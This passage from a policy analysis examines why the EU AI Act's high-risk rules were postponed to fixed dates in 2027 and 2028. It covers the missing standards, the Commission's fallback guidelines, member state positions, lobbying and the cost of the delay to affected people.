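The Commission appears not to have started any common specifications for high-risk systems by December 2026. According to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, its priorities for that year focused on procedures for general-purpose models, sandboxes and the supervisory role of its AI Office. The Advisory Forum was also barely ready to be consulted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting, on 16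 November 2026.

### The fallback guidelines

The Commission chose guidelines instead. It had hinted at this in April 2025, when the standards bodies already expected to finish in 2026. Regnier said then that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions to provide guidance to providers" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*).

On 15 December, less than a month after one of its officials had said there was "no plan B", the European Commission told member states that it was preparing guidelines as "a transitional instrument to bridge the gap" for the standards with the longest delays, while work on the standards continued. It aimed to publish the guidelines "well ahead of 2 December 2027". Its slides, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), listed common specifications among the tools that could support compliance, but the Commission promised to report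 progress only on standards and guidelines.

The plan became public in January 2026. CADE, citing documents seen by the news site Euractiv, described non-binding guidelines for use if the standards were still unavailable. The guidelines would clarify what the Act requires of providers and reduce pressure for another postponement.

The Commission did not tell governments which standards the guidelines would cover. The standards on bias and datasets are likely candidates, since work on both was well behind schedule. There is no sign that the Commission had published any of these guidelines by early December 2026.

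### Why guidelines cannot replace standards

A provider that follows a guideline gets no presumption of conformity. If an authority challenges its system, the provider can point out that it followed the Commission's recommendations, but it still has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Following a guideline also does not give providers access to the cheaper assessment routes for biometric systems and some products.

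The European Commission cannot fill the gap by making its guidelines binding. When governments asked about doing this for the guidelines on exemptions from the high-risk class, the Commission replied that guidelines are "by nature, non-binding interpretative tools". Making them binding would require a new power in the Act, according to its slides, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026).

Common specifications were the only alternative that could have matched the legal effect of harmonised standards, because Article 41 gives them the same presumption of conformity. In its FAQ, the European Commission calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards", and European Parliament Research makes a similar statement, but both are comparing standards with codes of practice, which do not carry it.

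Guidelines could still have answered many of the practical questions. For the CV-screening company, the Commission could have recommended comparing shortlisting rates for men and women, and described how to record and explain a gap. The company would then have known what an authority was likely to ask for. It would also have had some protection against a heavy fine, because member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties.

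Guidelines were also much easier to start than common specifications because Article 41's conditions do not apply to them. The Commission had known since September 2024 that the standards were significantly delayed. If it had begun drafting guidelines then, it would have had almost two years before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The shortage of experts would have made guidelines on bias difficult too, but it doesn't explain why the Commission had no guidance on the simpler requirements.

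### The other promised guidance

Besides the classification guidelines, the Commission is due to give providers and deployers several documents on high-risk systems. On 30 January 2026 it promised to develop guidance on many practical issues that year, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026).

| Guidance | Due date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) and duties of deployers (Article 26) | None | Commission still collecting ideas in May 2026 |
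| Responsibilities along the supply chain (Article 25) | None | Commission still collecting ideas in May 2026 |
| Substantial modification, meaning changes that require a new assessment | None | In preparation |
| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2025 | Draft published in September 2025 |
| Template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | None | In preparation |
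| Plan for monitoring systems after sale, with a template (Article 72) | 2 September 2027; originally 2 February 2026 | Not yet due |
| Combining the AI Act with Annex I product laws | 1 August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Simplified documentation and quality management for smaller firms (Articles 11 and 63) | None | Promised before the rules apply |

The guidance on the requirements is the closest substitute for the missing standards, but it has no deadline and was still at an early stage in spring 2026. The consultation on the classification guidelines, which opened in May, also asked for input on this guidance, including on responsibilities along the supply chain (humanxai, 2026).

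The missed deadline for the guidance on serious incidents has done less harm than it might have, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Commission told governments in December 2025 that duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on high-risk status therefore have no practical effect yet.

Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it. The AI Office has to develop a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool, to make this fundamental rights impact assessment simpler. Under the 2026 amendment, deployers can refer to their existing data protection assessment instead of repeating the same analysis.

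The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission proposed non-binding guidance instead, saying that stakeholders had strongly asked for flexibility. The final law calls for a voluntary template, with a new deadline of three months before the Annex III rules apply. A provider needs the monitoring plan in its technical documentation before it can sell a system, so a company that waits for the template will have to write its plan quickly.

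Manufacturers of Annex I products will have a year between the guidelines on combining the AI Act with existing product laws and the start of their duties in August 2028. They are also waiting for the Commission to decide which AI Act duties to limit because a product law already gives equal protection. These binding decisions are due by 2 August 2027, and until then a medical device maker can't be sure how much of the AI Act it will have to apply in addition to its existing rules.

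## How was the delay tied to the missing tools, and why did lawmakers choose fixed dates?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply after it had confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. Even without a decision, they would apply by 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I at the latest. The Parliament and the Council removed the decision and made these two deadlines the fixed start dates.

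### Which tools would have been enough?

The article that would have become law mentions "adequate measures" without naming any tools. The Commission named the three tools only in recital 22, where it wrote that the measures "may include harmonised standards, common specifications, and Commission guidelines", and in the explanatory memorandum, where it introduced them with "such as".

This wording made none of the three compulsory. The Commission could have waited for a complete set of standards or started the countdown with guidelines alone. It did not define "adequate", set itself no deadline for deciding, and did not have to consult the AI Board or put the decision to a vote of member states. It would also have been judging its own guidelines.

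The draft law's condition did not require harmonised standards to be in place, though some readers thought it did. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's December summary for clients, said the Commission would have to find "adequate harmonised standards" in place, which matches the official's "no plan B" remark.

The draft was also partly circular. The decision would have made Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems apply, and Section 1 includes Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish the classification guidelines. Read literally, the draft would have required the Commission to publish guidelines only after confirming that companies already had enough support. This was probably an oversight, but it would have let the Commission argue that its guidelines were no longer late.

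### The mechanism in dates

For each group, the rules would have started on whichever came first, the backstop date or the end of the six or twelve months:

| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | 1 May 2027 | 1 November 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 June 2028 |
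| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| After 2 August 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

A Commission decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected Annex III systems, because the backstop date would have come first. For Annex I systems, the cutoff would have been two months later.

Under the Commission's mechanism, the Annex III rules would have applied in December 2027 even if CEN and CENELEC had produced no standards. The mechanism could have made the rules start earlier than they do under the law that lawmakers adopted, but not later.

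How much earlier depends on what the Commission would have accepted as adequate. On 1 November 2026 it had one cited standard, a draft of the classification guidelines and no common specifications. It could hardly have called that adequate, so the scenario in the first row of the table was never likely.

If the Commission had insisted on the full set of standards, and CEN and CENELEC had finished them by the end of 2026, the decision could have come in late March 2027. The Annex III rules would then have started in late September, a little over two months before their backstop. If the standards had taken until the end of April 2027, the later date that CADE reported, the decision would have come in late July. That would have been too late to start the Annex III rules before their backstop, and the Annex I rules would have started about ten days before theirs.

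If the Commission had been willing to rely on guidelines, it could have acted sooner, but it would first have had to finish them.

### Why governments and Parliament wanted fixed dates

The Council acted first. *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 26 January 2026 that the Council's first compromise text replaced the mechanism with a fixed timeline and removed the Commission's power to trigger the duties early. The governments discussed that text on 30 January, along with an explanatory note from the Council presidency, *Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026).

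Their reasons are clearest in the comments that 21 member states sent in on the second compromise text by 26 February, which the Council of the EU circulated in March. Not all of them commented on the dates. Those that did mostly wanted certainty:

| Member state | Position on the timetable |
|---|---|
| Germany | Fixed extension of 12 months for both groups, with close monitoring of the standards |
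| Ireland | Fixed dates, as "essential" for legal certainty |
| Estonia | Fixed dates, and a duty on the Commission to provide the tools before them |
| Denmark | Fixed dates, with guidelines at least six months earlier |
| Sweden | Strong support for December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Hungary | Agreed with the new dates |
| Austria | Keep the original dates and delay only the penalties |

Germany gave the fullest explanation for preferring a fixed date. It supported the direction of the Commission's idea in principle, because it considered support tools, above all standards, indispensable. But it expected a flexible date to add complexity and prolong uncertainty, and it wanted companies to be able to prepare properly. It proposed starting the Annex III rules on 2 August 2027, four months before the date lawmakers chose.

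If lawmakers kept the flexible timeline, Germany wanted criteria for judging whether the tools were adequate and a stronger role for member states or the AI Board in applying those criteria. It pointed out that national authorities, not the Commission, would supervise most high-risk systems. The objection was fair because the draft would have let the Commission alone make the duties apply with six months' notice, whether or not those authorities were ready.

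The company selling CV-screening software illustrates the certainty argument. If the Commission's version had entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the final law did, the Annex III rules could have started applying at any time between 27 January and 2 December 2027, and the company would have had to plan for that ten-month window. The fixed date gave it sixteen months' notice of a single start date.

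Six months was also only half of the year Virkkunen had wanted between the standards and the rules. Annex III providers might have had less than six months if the backstop came first.

Parliament reasoned similarly. On 18 March 2026, its committees on the internal market and civil liberties adopted a joint position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the committees supported a delay because key standards might not be ready by August 2026, and chose fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty".

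Arba Kokalari, who led the work for the internal market committee, said that companies "need clarity on whether they are high risk or not". Only the classification guidelines, not a fixed date, could provide that clarity, and they were more than six weeks overdue by the day of the vote.

### The case for the conditional design

If missing tools are the reason for a delay, it makes sense to end the delay once companies have them, as the Commission's version would have done. People who apply for jobs or loans would then have had the Act's protection sooner. William Fry described the purpose as preventing a gap in which companies had to comply before technical standards existed. The draft would only have made that gap less likely, since the backstop could still have created one.

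The uncertainty was also limited, because every provider would have known the latest possible date from the beginning and would have had at least six months' warning of any earlier date, unless the backstop came first. A careful company could have prepared for the earlier start and lost little if the rules came later. William Fry similarly told clients to keep working on compliance, but its reason was that nobody could be sure the amendment would pass.

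Lawmakers could have kept the mechanism and fixed some of its faults by listing the required tools, giving the AI Board a say, and lengthening the notice period to a year. But with a year's notice, the mechanism would have had little effect. For the Annex III rules to apply before the backstop date, a decision would have had to come before 2 December 2026, and almost none of the standards were finished by then.

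The conditional design would also have given companies that build high-risk systems an incentive to delay the standards. These companies help write the standards, and slower work could have postponed their own duties. There is no evidence that any company would have acted on this, and the backstop limited how much time it could gain. Fixed dates remove the incentive because a late standard no longer gives companies extra time.

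Fixed dates were a reasonable choice given the state of the standards. They let companies and authorities plan, and probably gave up no more than two or three months of earlier protection, unless the Commission would have accepted guidelines in place of standards. Austria's alternative would have protected people starting in August 2026. Authorities could have given guidance and ordered corrections from the start, with fines coming later. But companies would still have had to comply without the tools, which most governments wanted to avoid.

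### From proposal to law

The Council and Parliament began their negotiations with the same two fixed dates, so the choice between fixed and conditional dates was settled early. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives the main steps up to June, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the final ones.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission presents its proposal |
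| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| 18 March | Parliament's two committees vote |
| 26 March | The full Parliament adopts its position |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the deal |
| 29 June | The Council approves it |
| 8 July | The presidents of the two institutions sign the law |
| 24 July | The law appears in the Official Journal |
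| 27 July | The law enters into force |

In its press release on the March position, the Council presidency promised "greater legal certainty" and said it had worked "with urgency" (reproduced in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*). Parliament's position later that month also aimed to ensure that standards and guidance were ready, according to *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026), a report by SCL, a technology law association.

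According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the negotiators failed to agree in April. They succeeded at the next attempt. The dates for high-risk systems were probably not the obstacle, since both sides already wanted the same ones.

Official sources differ on some dates. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the deal to 7 May, while a note the Council sent to delegations a week later gives 6 May. The timeline also gives national authorities until 2 December 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, but the binding deadline, published in the Official Journal, is 2 August 2027.

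The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note dated 22 June, recommended approving Parliament's text as an "A" item, which ministers normally pass without debate. Ministers gave the text final approval a week later.

The amendment entered into force in late July, on the third day after publication and six days before the Annex III rules would have begun. Until then, providers that relied on the delay were relying on a change that was not yet law. Finland had warned in February that companies needed to know the new dates well before August, and had opposed adding new bans that might slow the amendment down. Lawmakers still added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

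### What the final law blames, and what it requires

In recital 2 of the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU blame a compliance burden "heavier than expected" on late standards and late national arrangements for supervising AI and assessing products. Lawmakers took both causes almost word for word from the Commission's proposal. They added nothing about the classification guidelines, although the Commission was more than five months past its deadline for them when the presidents signed the law. They mention late guidance only in recital 40, which explains the new dates.

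The new dates postpone the rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems and by a year for Annex I systems. In February, Denmark had noticed that the compromise text also seemed to postpone the Commission's duty to publish the classification guidelines, and the final law exempts that duty from the delay. Denmark also wanted a guarantee that the guidelines would be available at least six months before the rules apply, but did not get one.

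Estonia also wanted the law to say that the Commission "must provide" standards, common specifications and guidelines before the new dates. Recital 40 says only that the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are in place "in due time". A recital explains a law but creates no duty by itself, and this one sets no date. Estonia's version would also have been hard to enforce, because the Commission cannot finish the standards itself.

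The deadline therefore no longer depends on when the tools arrive. If the standard on bias is still missing on 2 December 2027, the CV-screening company must comply with Article 10 anyway and defend its own method. Even if the Commission cited every standard in March 2027, the company could still wait until December to comply.

The fixed dates also determine which systems are exempt. Under Article 111, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market when they begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Spain wanted the same deadline for all older systems, arguing that they would otherwise lack effective oversight, but lawmakers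 did not accept this. If the rules had begun on 1 May 2027, the exemption would have closed to new systems seven months sooner. Software that changes often may lose the exemption quickly, but providers now have a reason to keep old designs.

Only another amendment could move the dates again. The current amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose a further delay for Annex III systems by about 27 March 2027, before anyone could be sure which standards would be ready.

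## Were the missing tools a good reason to delay the rules?

The missing tools were a good reason to give companies more time for the technical duties in Articles 9 to 15, especially for products that need an outside assessment. They were a weaker reason for the rest of the postponement, which covered duties that don't depend on any standard and widened an exemption for systems already on sale.

### The case for more time

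Without standards, a company risks paying for compliance twice. In August 2026, the company selling CV-screening software would have had to design its own test for bias and prepare to defend it. If the Commission had then cited a standard with a different test, the company would have had to repeat the work to gain the presumption of conformity.

Small firms would struggle most with the open wording of the duties. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, describe one alternative to standards as "extensive legal memorandums" and technical expert opinions, which a start-up can hardly afford. In their interviews with companies about the coming standards, one manufacturer said it could document how it had developed its system but did not know which ways of validating its performance would be acceptable.

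Authorities would also have lacked common criteria, so officials in two countries might have judged the same software differently. A financial technology start-up in the interviews had seen member states interpret the EU's second payment services directive in different ways.

Industry groups went further. *AI omnibus* (2026), a February position paper by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital companies, argues that without standards, guidance and working authorities "compliance is not realistically possible". Andrews quotes Chamber of Progress, a US technology trade group, which cited the Commission's own lateness in demanding that policymakers give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

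DIGITALEUROPE's claim is too strong, because a provider may comply by its own methods. A company might have to pay for some of the work twice, but it could keep most of its logs, documentation and list of risks when a standard arrived. Waiting would not remove that risk, because CEN and CENELEC plan to start revising the fast-tracked standards straight after publication. The strongest argument for delay is the lack of a common yardstick, which no company can create alone.

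### How much time do companies need?

Kilian and colleagues published their study on 24 March 2025, eight months before the Commission's proposal. They held in-depth interviews with 23 organisations that had between 5 and 4,000 employees and worked in fields from medical technology and finance to education and defence. They found:

- **Time:** most of the companies considered the August 2026 deadline impractical. They estimated that complying with a single technical standard typically takes 12 months, even with outside help.
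- **Gap:** the researchers expected the Commission to cite the standards in early 2026, which would have left six to eight months.
- **Cost:** companies expected to spend roughly €100,000 to €300,000 a year, and some also expected standards to take up 10 to 20% of their managers' time.
- **Readiness:** some established providers, particularly those already under medical device law, were more confident of meeting the deadline.

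The researchers recommended a delay of at least 12 months, so they wanted a delay even if the standards arrived roughly on the revised schedule.

The 12-month estimate is plausible but rough. The study's example is ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, so the companies were partly judging from experience with a different kind of standard. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the same study, gives a range of 6 to 12 months. The estimate also can't simply be multiplied by the roughly 35 standards that, according to the study, JTC 21 was planning, because some of them only define terms or support other standards, and a company can work on several at once.

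The sample was small and included defence firms, whose military systems the Act excludes. The study gives no number for the majority of companies that thought the deadline impractical. The authors also had interests of their own. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel also works. Jäck works for an institute linked to the venture capital firm General Catalyst. AI companies and their investors gain from later rules, though a testing company might well prefer earlier ones.

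The cost figures are a poor measure of the value of a delay, because they cover the full cost of compliance, most of which will still be necessary in 2027. But they are many times higher than the Commission's 2021 estimate of around €10,000 per company, which is another reason to doubt the official savings figures.

Growth-stage start-ups in several high-risk industries had been preparing since mid-2023, while early-stage start-ups said they could hardly plan without clear timelines and detailed guidance. This is a stronger argument for giving small and inexperienced firms extra time than for giving it to everyone, but lawmakers set the same dates for all companies.

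Those who wanted more time did not necessarily want to avoid the rules. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews and a workshop that autumn, found broad support for the Act's aims but also concern about putting it into practice.

DIGITALEUROPE wants at least 12 months between when a standard is cited and when the rules start to apply. For Annex III systems, only EN 18286 meets this test. Anyone who accepts the test as a condition for applying the law would have to support a second delay, and perhaps a third.

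### Do voluntary standards matter that much?

Nobody has to follow a harmonised standard, so the lack of one cannot make compliance impossible. Legally, this objection is correct.

Kilian and colleagues reply that standards are less voluntary in practice. They warn of a "negative conformity presumption", meaning that authorities may be suspicious of a company that has not followed a standard, and say this has happened in product safety law. But this can happen only once a standard exists. The bias standard was still unfinished in August 2026, so no authority could have blamed the CV-screening company for not following it.

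In 2026, companies lacked the presumption of conformity. This matters most for providers of biometric systems and some Annex I products, because they also lose access to a cheaper assessment. The CV-screening company would only have found it harder to prove that it complied.

Most Annex III providers are in the same position, yet the delay was sixteen months for their rules and only twelve for the Annex I rules. The Annex III delay was longer because those rules were originally due before the standards, whereas manufacturers of Annex I products would have had some months to use the standards if CEN and CENELEC had met their late-2026 target.

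### Who was responsible for the gap?

Critics objected that the Commission was citing a problem it had partly caused. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, pointed to the overdue guidelines on Article 6. Andrews quotes her as saying they were "fixed from the very beginning" and "supposed to give clarity". In her view, the Commission seemed to care more about changing the law than about doing what the law required of it.

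The proposal also created its own uncertainty. In February 2026 companies did not know whether the rules would start in August, and Caroli described everybody as "scrambling" to find out. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, contrasts this with the clear original deadline that companies had been working towards. The uncertainty lasted until July, so defenders of the delay have to weigh eight months of it against the delay's benefits.

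The best reply is that keeping the August date would have punished companies because others were late. The Commission was partly to blame, which is a reason to criticise it and perhaps to demand the guidelines sooner, but keeping the date would not have given a small provider a test for bias.

The EU's data protection authorities reached a similar, cautious view. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, they accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. Their view carries some weight because neither body gains commercially from later rules, and both had serious concerns about the proposal.

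Caroli also came to accept the new timetable. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) described the old deadline as "widely deemed unworkable for industry" and the negotiations as a "qualified success".

In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (July 2025), civil society groups wrote that industry was "mainly responsible" for delaying the standards and was now using that delay as a reason to postpone the rules. EDRi is a network of digital rights organisations. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* counts 43 associations behind the letter, including the European consumer organisation BEUC.

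The accusation goes beyond the evidence, because an impossible timetable and a shortage of specialists explain the late standards better than obstruction does. "Industry" is also too broad a term, since only a small fraction of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed took an active part in writing standards, and small firms said they lacked the staff and knowledge to do so. Even if large companies did slow the work, many of the firms asking for more time had no part in it.

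Postponing a law because the preparations are late can still set a bad example. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the civil liberties group Liberties' response to the Commission, argued that calls for a delay "must be rejected out of hand". The delay also gave companies that had done nothing the same extra time as those that had been preparing since 2023. The prepared companies keep their head start because the duties have not changed, but they spent their money earlier than they had to and may well wait longer next time.

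### What the delay costs other people

Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists tools for analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among the systems affected. Applicants and pupils have to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

Some people may never get the Act's protection, because the delay also moved the cut-off date for exempting older systems. The EDPB and the EDPS pointed this out, and had already objected to the exemption in 2021. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Caroli told Soares (2026) that hiring software could escape the Act this way.

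Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the later cut-off gives companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, because those systems carry the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory also expected a race to market. Both were predicting in April 2026 how companies would behave, but the incentive itself follows directly from the text of the law.

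The missing tools do not justify moving the cut-off for older systems. A company that launches a system in 2026 without a standard can still bring it into line once the standard exists. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties to December 2027 and left the cut-off at August 2026. Companies would have had the same time to prepare, and systems launched between those dates would eventually have had to comply.

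The EDPB and the EDPS also asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. This would have been practical for at least one duty. Under Article 26, employers that use high-risk software to help make decisions about job applicants must tell the applicants that they are using it. None of the ordered standards has to cover how to write that notice, and recruitment software that scores applicants is clearly high-risk. Lawmakers still postponed this duty along with the technical ones.

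Other duties of deployers would have been harder to keep on the original schedule. An employer needs the provider's instructions to oversee the software properly, and the provider would not yet have had to supply them. Splitting the duties would also have complicated the timetable. These are fair reasons to postpone most of the package, but they hardly apply to a short notice to applicants.

Supporters of the delay can also point out that people have some protection in the meantime, because EU data protection law and the bans on discrimination already apply to CV-screening software. But under those laws, the person treated unfairly usually has to notice it and complain, while the AI Act would make the provider look for the problem before selling the product.

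Many civil society groups objected to more than the dates. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* describes a letter from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposing the Commission's plan to end registration for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The data protection authorities also opposed that plan, and lawmakers kept a shorter form of registration. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* still concludes that the final deal "delays safeguards, weakens transparency and creates new loopholes".

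### Late authorities and too few assessors

The other official reason for the delay was that member states had been slow to name their enforcement bodies. Several still had not done so in early 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The two reasons are connected. DIGITALEUROPE reports that several authorities did not expect to be able to enforce the rules fully before 2027, in particular because standards and guidance were repeatedly delayed.

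Companies can still comply before a national authority is in place, though. A provider of CV-screening software, for example, can test for bias and keep logs even if the country has nobody to check its work. A missing authority would therefore be a better reason to postpone inspections and fines, as Austria proposed, than to postpone the duties.

Some products, however, cannot legally go on sale without an assessment body's approval. DIGITALEUROPE says that the bodies approved under existing product laws are not automatically equipped or willing to assess AI, and that many already have little spare capacity. Companies in the 2025 interviews feared a repeat of the delays they had seen under the medical device rules.

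A shortage of assessors may be as good a reason as the missing standards to delay the rules for these products, though finished standards would let some manufacturers avoid the outside assessment. The shortage is irrelevant to most Annex III systems.

### Lobbying and pressure from Washington

Industry lobbied openly for a delay. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for a 24-month delay in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, citing slow work on standards. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness started the EU's drive for simpler rules, called for a pause, according to PYMNTS's *Draghi Calls for Pause on Implementing EU’s AI Act* (2025).

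Business also had better access to the Commission than its critics did. Soares cites an analysis by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that found 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. Vranken described one consultation on AI policy with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. At another event, the organisers polled participants on which rules were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". According to Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025), the same two campaign groups put Big Tech's spending on lobbying in Brussels that year at over €151 million.

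These facts show pressure and access, but they don't show that the lobbying caused the delay. The spending figure is also not specific to the high-risk rules. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline and the lobbying continued between July 2025, when the Commission ruled out a pause, and November, when it proposed one.

Lawmakers' response to industry's other demands is more revealing. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a quick, separate law for the delay, to leave time to push for deeper changes to the Act, but did not get one. According to Caroli, industry also pressed relentlessly to take all regulated products out of the Act's direct scope. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied other governments and the Commission for this in person, but most member states had little sympathy, and only machinery, one of twelve sectors, got this treatment.

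The same governments largely accepted the new dates for high-risk systems, which suggests that the late standards persuaded people whom lobbying alone did not. Lobbying may still have influenced the choice of remedy, though this is an inference from the sequence of events and no published document proves it. The Commission could have rushed out interim guidelines or postponed only the fines, but it chose the option that businesses had been requesting for months.

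The evidence that US pressure caused the delay is weaker. Verdict says that the US Mission to the EU reportedly lobbied against the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and that President Donald Trump threatened tariffs over EU digital rules he considered discriminatory. Verdict's examples of those rules are data and privacy laws, so neither the lobbying nor the threat was specifically about the high-risk rules. According to Andrews, members of the European Parliament noted that the Commission's proposal followed months of pressure from Washington. That pressure may have made the Commission more willing to loosen its digital laws in general, but European companies and governments wanted this delay for their own reasons, and it would probably have happened without the United States.

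### Did the extra time mend anything?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that by delaying the rules, the EU "only bought (itself) more time". She considers the Act too demanding, so her criticism of the delay is nearly the opposite of EDRi's.

She argues mainly that the Act's problems lie in its design. The standards have to work for healthcare, policing and education, and she thinks a standard that suits one sector may be almost meaningless in another. Companies may also face overlapping assessments under several laws, with too few bodies qualified to carry them out. A later date changes neither problem, so a provider waiting for a standard in 2026 could still be waiting in December 2027, with the same uncertainty.

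She also answers those who see the delay as a loss for fundamental rights, arguing that rules that are too complex or unclear lead to inconsistent enforcement and favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time. That is a good argument for clearer rules, but it does little to justify the delay, because by her own account the delay left most of the rules as unclear as before.

Raposo somewhat understates what the amendment changed. It rewrote the definition of a safety component and simplified the approval of assessment bodies, though she doubts there will be enough qualified bodies for this to work. Six weeks after her article appeared, the Commission cited the standard EN 18286, so more time can lead to standards, though it has led to only one so far.

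Her doubt about general standards is harder to answer. A standard that covers every sector probably has to leave each provider to set its own limits, as the draft on risk management does. The delay may give the CV-screening company a test to run, but the company will still have to choose its own passing score.
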